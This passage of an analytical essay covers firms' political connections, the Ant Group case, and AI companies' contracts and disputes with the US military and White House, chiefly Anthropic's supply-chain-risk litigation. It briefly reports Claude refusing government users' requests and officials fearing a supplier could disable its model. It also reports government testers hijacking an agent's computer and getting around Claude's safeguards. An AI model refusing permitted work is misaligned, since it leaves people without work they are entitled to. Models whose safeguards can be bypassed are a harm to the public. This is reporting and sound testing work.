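Researchers have found similar gains in the United States. According to ProMarket, firms whose directors had personal ties to the winner of a presidential primary gained about 1 percent in value, or roughly $45 million per primary, compared with firms tied to the same party but not to the winner. In *Politics and Finance*, a review of the field, Akey, Gupta and Lewellen (2025) report that share prices also rise when executives meet a sitting president.

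A company's share price reflects what investors expect its owners to receive. Investors may expect contracts, cheaper loans, lenient inspectors or just a better reputation, and the price doesn't show which. They can also be wrong. Even when they correctly expect the state to change a decision, a rise in the share price shows only that the change will help the owners.

These studies can also miss influence that doesn't raise profits, so they can't show that such influence is absent. For example, if a cooperating company persuaded a ministry to collect less data about citizens, that might not raise its profits or its share price.

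### Favours that researchers could count

Some researchers have measured government decisions directly. Faccio, Masulis and McConnell (2006), in *Political Connections and Corporate Bailouts*, followed 450 connected firms in 35 countries from 1997 to 2002. Governments were significantly more likely to bail out these firms than similar firms without connections. Among the firms that got bailouts, the connected ones performed worse, which suggests that officials were not simply rescuing the better companies.

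The most detailed American evidence concerns the tariffs that the first Trump administration put on Chinese goods from 2018. Importers could request exemptions for products from the Office of the US Trade Representative, which alone decided. In *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2024) collected 7,015 requests from listed companies, of which officials approved 14.6 percent. They compared these decisions with each company's campaign donations and lobbying in the 2016 election cycle, before anyone knew about the tariffs.

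An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how much companies typically differ) in donations to Republicans raised a company's chance of approval by 3.94 percentage points. An increase of one standard deviation in donations to Democrats reduced the chance by 3.40 points, and in lobbying it added 2.15 points. Companies that hired lobbyists who had worked or would later work for the Trump administration also did better.

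Fotak and his co-authors concluded from these results that officials were rewarding friends and punishing opponents. Lobbying might work by giving officials information, since a lobbyist can explain why a part is available only in China, but it is hard to see how a donation to a Democrat would make a company's explanation worse.

The favouritism had limits. Requests that met the official criteria were also more likely to be approved. Fotak and colleagues estimated that without political spending there would have been about 930 approvals instead of 1,024, so most successful companies would probably have been approved anyway. The Commerce Department ran a separate exemption process for steel and aluminium, overseen by an inspector general, and donations made no difference there. The two programmes covered different goods, so oversight may not fully explain the different results.

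An approved tariff exemption applied to every importer of the product, so a connected company's success also helped its competitors. This makes the exemptions look a little more like influence, but the company had only obtained an exception for something it bought, and the tariffs stayed in place.

The issue has returned with the newer tariffs. In February 2026 Democratic Senators Ron Wyden and Chris Van Hollen accused the administration of running a closed-door process that gave relief largely to the politically connected, according to Connecticut Public (2026). Their accusation is not a measured finding.

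Akey and his co-authors describe many other studies of government decisions:

| Decision | What researchers found |
|---|---|
| American government contracts | Connected firms got better terms and could more easily renegotiate them |
| Action by the Securities and Exchange Commission | Firms that had donated or lobbied were less likely to face it and paid smaller penalties |
| Environmental enforcement in the US | Connected firms had fewer recorded violations |
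| Votes on American sugar subsidies | Donations from the industry made the same legislator likelier to vote to keep them |
| South Korean government contracts | Connected firms got preferential access, and the contracts performed poorly |

The sugar votes are the clearest case of money affecting a general policy. Akey and colleagues say that relatively few studies have shown such an effect on votes, partly because firms give to legislators who already agree with them. Legislators can also change or block a bill before any vote, which vote counts would miss.

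All of these results follow Stigler's pattern, in which the firm or its industry benefits. They mostly concern donations, family ties and directors, whereas the seat-at-the-table argument is about cooperation. Fewer studies examine what connected firms give in return. Desai and Olofsgård (2011), in *The Costs of Political Influence*, surveyed firms in developing countries and found that influential ones faced lighter regulation but kept more workers than they needed. Marianne Bertrand and her co-authors found that connected French firms increased employment in contested areas in election years and were less profitable.

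### When the patron loses office

Political connections can lose their value quickly. When Senator Henry Jackson, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, died unexpectedly in 1983, shares of companies tied to him fell, and shares of companies tied to his successor on the committee rose. Akey and his co-authors report that Egyptian firms linked to groups competing for power during the Arab Spring lost value as protests made their group less likely to keep power.

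*Does Democratization Promote Competition?*, a World Bank study, used a census of Indonesian factories to follow the firms that Fisman's method could not track after 1998. Firms connected to Suharto lost a lot of market share after he resigned, but competition in the industries they had dominated improved only modestly.

Chen and Kung (2019) studied what "princeling" firms, those tied to relatives of Politburo members, paid for land in China. City governments are the only sellers, so the state decides the price. Manso (2025), in *Are Princelings Truly Busted?*, checked their work and found that 388,903 of the 1,208,621 recorded sales duplicated other records. Some of these were sales of separate but identical plots, but many were errors. Removing all of them did not change the conclusion that princeling firms paid less. They paid about 55 percent less than other buyers of land within 500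 metres, after allowing for size, use and quality.

The discount did not shrink detectably after the connected official retired, but it fell from about 60 percent to 46 percent after Xi Jinping began his anti-corruption campaign in 2012. Central inspections had a much larger effect. Manso's estimates imply that they cut the discount from about 56 percent to 14 percent. Retired patrons apparently still had friends in office, but local officials became much more careful when they feared being investigated themselves.

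### Ant Group

Ant Group, the financial company behind the payment app Alipay, had several of the connections that these studies count. It grew out of the online retailer Alibaba, whose co-founder Jack Ma controlled Ant and was a member of the Communist Party. China's national pension fund had bought shares in Ant. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that Ant's less visible investors included a firm co-founded by a grandson of Jiang Zemin, the former president.

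Officials had also been lenient with Ant. By June 2020 it had arranged about 1.7 trillion yuan of consumer loans while keeping only about 2 percent of them on its own books, so banks and other investors carried most of the risk. No public record shows that Ant's political connections produced the rules, though the leniency could be read as a sign of influence. Chinese leaders had encouraged online finance in general since about 2014.

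In October 2020 Ma criticised Chinese regulators at a conference in Shanghai and said the country's banks had a pawnshop mentality because they lent only against collateral. Ant was about to sell shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong for more than $34 billion, which would have been the largest share sale ever, and the securities regulator had already approved it. On 2 November officials summoned Ma and published draft rules requiring online lenders to fund at least 30 percent of loans they made jointly with banks. If the rules had applied to all of Ant's consumer loans, Ant would have had to fund more than 500 billion yuan of them itself, instead of about 35 billion. The next day the Shanghai exchange suspended the sale, two days before trading was due to begin.

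Ma's speech and the company's loans are both plausible reasons for stopping the sale. Regulators had good grounds to worry about a lender that carried so little of the risk on its loans, and they could hardly have written the rules in nine days. But they had let the sale proceed until Ma spoke, and the Journal reported that Xi himself decided to stop it.

Ant and Alibaba then gave up a great deal:

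| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | Alibaba paid an antitrust fine of 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) and had to stop making merchants sell only on its sites |
| April 2021 | Ant agreed to become a financial holding company supervised by the central bank |
| September 2021 | Alibaba pledged 100 billion yuan ($15.5 billion) to Xi's "common prosperity" programme for reducing inequality |
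| January 2023 | Ma gave up control of Ant, and his share of the votes fell from more than 50 percent to about 6 |
| July 2023 | Regulators fined Ant 7.1 billion yuan ($985 million) |

The pledge is the clearest concession, since no law required it. In July 2023 Ant offered to buy back shares at a price that valued the company at about $79 billion, down from about $315 billion at the time of its planned share sale. Ma's speech doesn't explain all of this loss, because the government was also cracking down on other internet companies.

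Ma moved to Japan and kept a low profile. In February 2025 he reappeared at a meeting in Beijing between Xi and the heads of China's top technology companies, though he wasn't among the six who spoke (OPB, *To instill confidence, China tries to reassure private entrepreneurs of support*, 2025). Several companies' shares rose by around 5 percent that day (Caixin Global, *Will the Stock Rally Sparked by President Xi's Symposium Endure?*, 2025), but the gains after a similar meeting in 2018 had not lasted. In April 2025 China passed a law to protect private businesses, but the government had already published a draft the previous October, before the meeting.

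Officials continued to restrict Ant. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that Ant had paused plans to issue a stablecoin, a digital token tied to an ordinary currency, in Hong Kong after regulators in Beijing objected. Alibaba, one of Apple's AI partners in China, has recovered more of its standing than Ant. This is probably because Xi's government wants strong Chinese AI companies while the United States restricts China's access to chips, more than because of anything Ma did to repair his connections.

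## AI companies and the US military, 2017 to 2026

Most studies of connected firms counted favours the firms received for themselves. AI companies that work for the US military say they also want influence over how it uses their products. Google was the first large company to learn what happens when an AI supplier withdraws.

### Google and Project Maven

In April 2017 the Defense Department started Project Maven to analyse drone video with artificial intelligence, because its drones recorded far more than analysts could watch. Google joined that September as a subcontractor. Its software picked out objects such as vehicles, and the company said the work was for "non-offensive uses only".

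Gizmodo revealed Google's role in Project Maven in March 2018. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel the contract, and about a dozen resigned. Google had told staff that the contract was worth $9 million, but internal emails obtained by reporters suggested that executives hoped for as much as $250 million a year. On 1 June Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told employees that the company would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019. A week later Google published principles for its AI work and promised not to build weapons. It said it would still work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

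The Pentagon continued Maven with other companies, including Palantir, Amazon and Microsoft. In 2024 Palantir won a contract worth up to $480 million for the software that grew out of Maven, and a year later the Pentagon raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion. The state got the technology without Google, as the seat-at-the-table argument predicts. Google's exit may have slowed Maven, but nobody has published a measure of any delay.

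Google's decision to leave its Pentagon contract may have affected policy more than the contract did. Officials worried openly about losing Silicon Valley's engineers. In 2018 they asked the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, to propose ethical principles for military AI. The Defense Department adopted five in February 2020, including one that people must be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Google's decision probably helped put the subject on the agenda, although Schmidt's panel had its own access to officials and the department might have written similar principles anyway.

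Google's refusal did not last. In December 2022 it became one of four companies sharing a military cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. On 4 February 2025 it dropped its promise not to build weapons. Senior Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development" and that companies should work with governments that share their values.

### What the companies said

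In October 2018, as Google was leaving military work, Microsoft argued for staying. Its president, Brad Smith, wrote that withdrawing would reduce the company's chance to take part in the debate about responsible use.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, prohibited "military and warfare" uses until January 2024. Two years later it was defending a contract for classified military work. The company wrote in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the administration's new name for the Defense Department, that a good future required "deep collaboration between AI efforts and the democratic process" and that it wanted the people defending the country to have the best tools.

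Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, asked for less. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February 2026 that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". Anthropic relied on contract terms that ruled out a few uses in advance. Such terms depend less on officials' willingness to listen than taking part in their discussions does, but the terms last only as long as the customer accepts them.

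### The contracts of July 2025

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI to build prototypes of AI tools. The Intercept sued for the records and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, published in September 2026, the exchange ran in both directions:

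| What each company agreed to provide | What each company could receive |
|---|---|
| Its best models, and prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting" | Up to $200 million |
| Briefings on how its models performed and what was coming next | Briefings on military missions and threats |
| Feedback on the Pentagon's strategy for adopting AI | The Pentagon's plans for adopting AI |
| Forecasts of the risks of future models | Data for testing models on military tasks |

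Google was also to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI and to lead seminars on its responsible use. All four companies agreed to join tabletop exercises, in which engineers and officials play through an imagined crisis.

The AI companies' access is unusually well documented. These contracts state that the companies will advise on strategy, while the telegraph companies' arrangement was apparently never put in writing. But the AI companies were advising on products they sell. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI engineer now at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that letting companies report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest. A company asked how the military should adopt its product is also unlikely to recommend buying less of it.

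The first public test of the advice came six months later, on 9 January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued the department's AI strategy. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the military use a product for anything the law allows, with no further limits set by the seller.

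Anthropic had been arguing against that clause in private emails since December. The contracts show that it did not get its way on the question it cared about most, even though it was a paid adviser. The released pages don't reveal what the other three companies advised, and one of them may have favoured the clause, so we can't conclude that nobody listened to the companies.

### Anthropic's two limits

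Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the history of the dispute. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the military used a special version called Claude Gov. Its terms were looser than the commercial ones. They allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system chooses and attacks targets by itself.

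The government accepted these two limits for about two years. During that time it gave Anthropic a top secret clearance, after 18 months of vetting, and awarded it the July 2025 contract. This was influence in a literal sense, because officials bought a product on terms they would not have written themselves. But nobody has shown that the terms stopped the military from doing anything it wanted to do.

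Anthropic had no direct view of how the military used Claude and no technical way to enforce the limits on that use. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren in 2026, he said he did not know.

In autumn 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform for staff, and told Anthropic to remove all the restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its two limits, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the consequences of a mistake, and that AI makes possible a kind of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

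Two incidents increased officials' distrust. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits at a meeting on 4 December, but only if officials called the company in real time to request them. Then, after American forces captured Venezuela's president on 3 January, an Anthropic executive questioned Palantir, which supplies software for military operations, about Claude's role. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company did not object to Claude's use. Michael wrote that the episode had made officials wonder whether Anthropic might disable its software.

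The blogger thezvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, called "all lawful use" highly unusual language. It is unusual for software, which customers normally license under the seller's terms, but close to normal for weapons, whose makers have no control over them after delivery.

### The deadline

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Using the Act would have implied that the department needed Claude, which was at odds with treating it as a risk.

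Anthropic refused on 26 February. Amodei wrote that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. He had repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the military six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received it on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

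The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, but Anthropic estimated that the full set of restrictions imposed as punishment could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted the company in alarm. Anthropic could afford to refuse the Pentagon because it had so many other customers, the kind of outside option that Hirschman thought made objections effective. Hegseth's order targeted its business with those customers. The government can do the same to almost any American company, because so many firms sell something to the military.

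The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets, despite the ban. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Amodei discussed it with senior White House officials. The NSA and NASA soon began using it. Agencies came back because Anthropic was hard to replace, but this did not protect it from punishment, although the same advantage had apparently protected SpaceX the year before.

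### What OpenAI obtained

Hegseth had said that other vendors were available, and on 27 February OpenAI agreed to supply its models for classified work. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed". Google and xAI soon reached agreements too.

OpenAI said it had secured three "red lines" that ruled out mass domestic surveillance, the directing of autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It claimed this gave more protection than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's. The contract language OpenAI published is weaker than its description of the red lines.

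| Subject | What OpenAI says the agreement rules out | What the published language says |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Directing autonomous weapons | The system will not independently direct them where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | Mass domestic surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Other decisions | High-stakes automated decisions | No such decisions where the same authorities require a human to approve them |

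The weapons clause in OpenAI's contract prohibits only what other rules already prohibit, and the department writes some of those rules. Its main directive on autonomous weapons, from January 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and does not ban them. OpenAI says the contract holds the department to today's rules even if it later changes them. The published text gives a date for the directive in a sentence about testing, but the sentence on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date, so a lawyer could argue either that today's rules are fixed or that later changes would apply.

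OpenAI also relies on technical limits. The military reaches its models only through the cloud, OpenAI runs its own safety filters, and its engineers with security clearances work alongside the users. The company argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the contract doesn't allow. The cloud-only restriction makes such a weapon harder to build, but a drone with a satellite link could in principle take instructions from a model running elsewhere.

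The surveillance clause is stronger. On 2 March, after a weekend of public criticism, OpenAI and the department added that the ban covers deliberate tracking of Americans with personal data bought from companies. American agencies have bought such data without warrants, so the addition appears to rule out something the law may allow. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use the service.

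OpenAI, which cooperated, got a written limit on surveillance that the department's own "any lawful use" policy would not have produced, and the limit protects people other than the firm. In the dealings between AI companies and the military, this is the best evidence that cooperation gives a firm influence. OpenAI does not deserve all the credit, because Anthropic's refusal had just made surveillance the subject of a national argument. The 2006 change to the NSA's collection of call records also came after publicity. The limit covers only deliberate surveillance, and OpenAI's stated remedy for a breach is to end the contract.

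Outsiders can't check how the limits work. The amendment that The Intercept obtained is dated 27 February, before the surveillance language was added, and the government redacted its entire "System Oversight" section. The amendment confirms that OpenAI's engineers can work in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands that run military operations. The documents released for Google and xAI contain no oversight section, but the government has not yet produced their agreements for classified work.

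Two of the released documents indicate that the department asked OpenAI to minimise how often its model refused military requests. OpenAI and the department said these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract has no such provision. If so, the department may have dropped the demand because OpenAI objected, which would show that the company had influence. It may also have had its own reasons. Only the unredacted contract and the negotiating emails could show which explanation is right.

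OpenAI also asked the government to offer the same terms to every AI company and to try to resolve the dispute with Anthropic, and it told officials that Anthropic should not be designated a risk. Hegseth signed the designation three days after OpenAI published this position. The department did plan a working group with the leading AI companies, which would give them more access.

OpenAI's account makes the case against Anthropic harder to understand. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety filters and can update them while the military uses its models. Once Claude Gov was installed, Anthropic could not alter the models, shut them down or see what users typed. If a supplier's control over a working model were the main danger, OpenAI's arrangement would be the riskier one. The obvious difference is that OpenAI had accepted use for "all lawful purposes" and Anthropic had not.

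### Two laws, two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. It filed both suits on 9 March. On 26 March Lin blocked the President's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under the older law. The administration then removed those labels and took steps to let agencies and contractors keep using Claude, according to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*.

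The appeals court in Washington refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military purchases during a war, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The refusal left contractors unable to use Claude on defence contracts, MeriTalk reported.

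The final rulings came a month apart:

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | An older law on national security systems (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
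| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had one first | Anthropic had a fair one afterwards |
| Winner | Anthropic, on nearly all claims | The government, by two votes to one |

Lin found the government's evidence thin. The government's whole rationale came from a four-page memo in which Michael wrote that Anthropic's "hostile" conduct in the press had raised the risk. By the summer the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, one whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Its remaining rationale was that officials did not trust the company. Lin ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech.

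Evidence also supports the majority's view of the motive in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Amodei had called publicly for AI safety rules for years without being punished, and Hegseth acted when Anthropic missed his deadline. Both explanations can be partly right. The refusal explains why the department stopped buying, but it doesn't explain why Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from every company that sells to the military, which the publicity explains better.

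### Why a supplier's control counted as a risk

The 2018 law covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product in order to "deny" its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, gave both words a neutral meaning. He took "manipulate" to mean arrange, operate or control skilfully, and "deny" to mean decline to allow, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology industry group that had supported Anthropic in court. On this reading a company can pose a supply-chain risk openly and with good intentions, because the test is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

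The judges then applied this to how AI companies build models. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a set of principles and refuse certain tasks, and Claude had refused requests from government users more than once. One refusal occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic fixed the problem, and Lin gave the case little weight. But the D.C. Circuit treated the refusals as evidence that Anthropic's choices could stop the government from doing its work.

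Anthropic answered that it had no "back door" or "kill switch". The majority replied that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). This is the strongest part of the ruling, because AI models go out of date within months and a military that relies on Claude therefore also relies on decisions Anthropic has yet to make. The department tests each version before using it and could reject a bad one, but tests may miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations.

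At the May hearing, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, had similarly warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines" (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*). Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

But this reasoning applies to every company that builds such models. All the leading ones train their models to refuse some requests, and none can fully predict what a model will do. The law allows the department to exclude a supplier but doesn't require it to, so officials can exclude a company that doesn't sign while overlooking the same risk in one that does.

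Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected to this in her dissent. Because the word "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", she read it as covering subversive acts carried out by deception. She did not think Congress had meant it to include a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits on its product. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

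Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to rehear the case because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample. The label under the 2018 law remains in force, although Anthropic also takes part in the voluntary White House accord of September 2026.

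### Who should decide

The government's best argument is about accountability, since voters can remove a president but not a company's board. If each supplier set its own forbidden uses, American forces would fight under rules written by unelected people, and commanders could not be sure that a tool would work when needed. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a company supplying something the military depends on while keeping control over its lawful uses. The appeals court majority took a similar view, writing that the President and the Secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

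This argument is most convincing against limits that a supplier interprets as events unfold. If Michael described the December meeting accurately, officials would have had to phone a private company for permission in the middle of an operation, so their refusal is understandable. The argument is weaker against a fixed limit in an agreement both sides signed in advance, because officials know about the limit and can plan around it.

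The company's arguments for its two limits differ in strength. Amodei said that the weapons limit came from understanding "how these particular models behave". An engineer needs no leverage to give this kind of advice, since no commander wants a weapon that picks the wrong target. Officials could also test the claim themselves. The surveillance limit is about what the government ought to do, and a technology company has no special authority on that question. But a citizen can decline to help with a task they think is wrong, and it isn't clear why a company shouldn't be able to do the same.

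The company's side can also point to the word "lawful", because the executive branch interprets the law for itself, sometimes in secret. The NSA, for example, collected internet records in bulk for more than two years before the Justice Department decided that this was illegal. A phone company that had promised to help with any lawful use would have had no way to tell whether the collection was lawful.

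Nobody in the dispute claims the Pentagon must buy Claude. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch. The courts disagree about how much further the government may go. Under the September ruling, the government can also bar its contractors from using a company's product in defence work because the company won't drop a limit it stated openly.

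## AI and chip companies and the White House, 2023 to 2026

The leading AI companies' dealings with the White House span two presidencies, unlike Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which took place under one. These dealings can therefore show how much of what a company wins from one administration lasts into the next.

### Promises to Biden

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that seven companies had voluntarily committed to ensuring their AI products were safe before release (Associated Press, *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden's AI safeguards*, 2023). The seven were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more, including Nvidia and Palantir, joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

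The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, share what they learned about risks, and label AI-generated pictures and sound. They also promised to protect their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone would need to run a copy. The promises would last until regulations covered the same issues. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any already released.

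Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no items drawn from their promises, using public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Apple lowest, with 13. The average for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

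These scores probably understate what the companies did. Companies got no credit for work they didn't disclose, and they have good reasons to keep security arrangements private. Some of the 16 also train few models of their own. But the White House had set up no way to monitor the promises, so neither officials nor the public could easily tell whether a company that disclosed little had kept them.

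The Biden administration presented the commitments as interim measures while it prepared an executive order, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of a September 2023 fact sheet. President Biden signed the order on 30 October. Companies had promised to test their models and share information. The order used the Defense Production Act to require them to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and to hand over the results of their safety tests. Companies had some influence, since officials built on practices the companies had accepted, but officials had planned an order anyway and went further than the promises did.

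President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule to make the reports regular but never finished it. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, now lists the order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. Trump did not undo the voluntary commitments, as Wang and colleagues point out, but they had never been binding.

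### The tests that continued

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their major models before and after release. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a permanent agency that writes technical standards. Tech Policy Press's *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* called the agreement a significant step towards transparency but said its practical effects were still unclear.

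In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on national security and American competitiveness. The testing continued, and that September OpenAI reported that the centre's staff had found a way to take over the computer its ChatGPT agent was using, and that the company had fixed the problem within one business day. Anthropic said that government testers had found ways around Claude's safeguards, which it then rebuilt.

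These agreements are the most durable result of the companies' cooperation with the Biden administration. They survived partly because the new administration gave up nothing by keeping them and learned from them what the models could do. A permanent agency ran them, which probably also helped. But in the reported cases the tests changed the companies' products, and there is no comparable public example of the companies using them to change a government decision.

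The companies also made proposals of their own, with mixed results:

| Proposal | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A federal agency to license the most capable models | OpenAI's Sam Altman, May 2023 | No government adopted it, and OpenAI stopped pressing for it |
| Dropping Biden's limits on how many AI chips most countries could buy | Nvidia, among others, January 2025 | The Commerce Department dropped them in May 2025 |
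| Tighter limits on chip sales to China | Anthropic, March 2025 | The administration tightened them in April and then loosened them |
| A federal law overriding state AI laws | OpenAI, among others, March 2025 | The Senate voted 99 to 1 against a version in July 2025; Trump ordered lawsuits against state laws that December |

After January 2025, the most successful proposals asked the government to do less. Nvidia and OpenAI may have persuaded Trump's officials, or they may have asked for what those officials already wanted. A clearer test would be a decision that the same administration made and then reversed.

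### Nvidia and the H20

Nvidia designs most of the chips that train and run advanced AI models, and American export rules determine which of them it can sell to China. Washington barred the best ones in October 2022 and a slower version a year later. Nvidia then designed the H20, a chip weak enough to stay within the limits. Few customers outside China wanted it, so Nvidia had made a specialised investment that exposed it to hold-up.

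On 9 April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had attended a dinner at Trump's Mar-a-Lago club days earlier, and NPR reported that after the dinner the White House had dropped its plan to restrict sales of the chip. Either the report was wrong or the White House soon reversed its decision. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for H20 chips and components it could no longer use.

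Huang continued to argue that Chinese developers would keep building on American technology if they could buy it, and that a ban would hand the market to Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips. He was in Riyadh in May when Trump visited Saudi Arabia, and he met Trump at the White House on 10 July. Four days later Nvidia announced that officials had assured it they would grant the licences.

By the standard set out at the start, this is strong evidence of influence. The government reversed a written decision three months after the company objected, with no court ruling or election in between. Officials also repeated Huang's reasoning. Lutnick said on television that the United States wanted to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology.

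Another plausible cause was the trade truce the two governments had reached in June, under which China would resume exports of rare-earth magnets. Lutnick said the H20 was part of that deal. But Chinese negotiators could have asked for many things, and Huang's campaign had given Trump a reason to see this one as a minor concession. The truce and the campaign probably both mattered.

AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, got the same permission for its own chip, although its chief executive had been much less visible in Washington than Huang. Huang's access didn't get Nvidia better terms than AMD got, though it may have got both companies a better rule.

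### A share of the revenue

Huang met Trump again on 6 August, and the Commerce Department began issuing licences within days. Trump then revealed that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from the licensed sales in China. He said he had asked for 20 percent and Huang had talked him down.

The payment was legally doubtful. The Constitution prohibits taxes on exports, and the export control law of 2018 prohibits fees for licences. At the end of August, the government still had not published a rule for collecting the money.

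Nvidia's overall gross margin, the part of its revenue left after the cost of making its products, is about 70 percent. At that margin, giving the government 15 percent of revenue would take about a fifth of the gross profit on each chip. That is a lot, but because the alternative was to sell nothing, Nvidia would have gained from almost any share below 70 percent. The government could therefore have asked for much more.

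The agreement brought in very little because China's government discouraged its companies from buying the chips. On 31 July the internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained back doors, which the company denied. Officials then questioned large technology firms about their orders, and the Financial Times reported that Lutnick's remark about addiction had offended Chinese leaders. In September China's competition regulator said that Nvidia had broken antitrust law, and the internet regulator told companies to stop buying another chip Nvidia had made for them. Nvidia's H20 sales were only about $50 million in the quarter to October. Even if all those sales were in China, 15 percent of them would be $7.5 million.

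Nvidia persuaded Washington to allow sales to China, but Beijing's refusal made that permission almost worthless. Nvidia had argued in part that the sales would keep China dependent, which was also a good reason for Beijing to reject them.

### The H200

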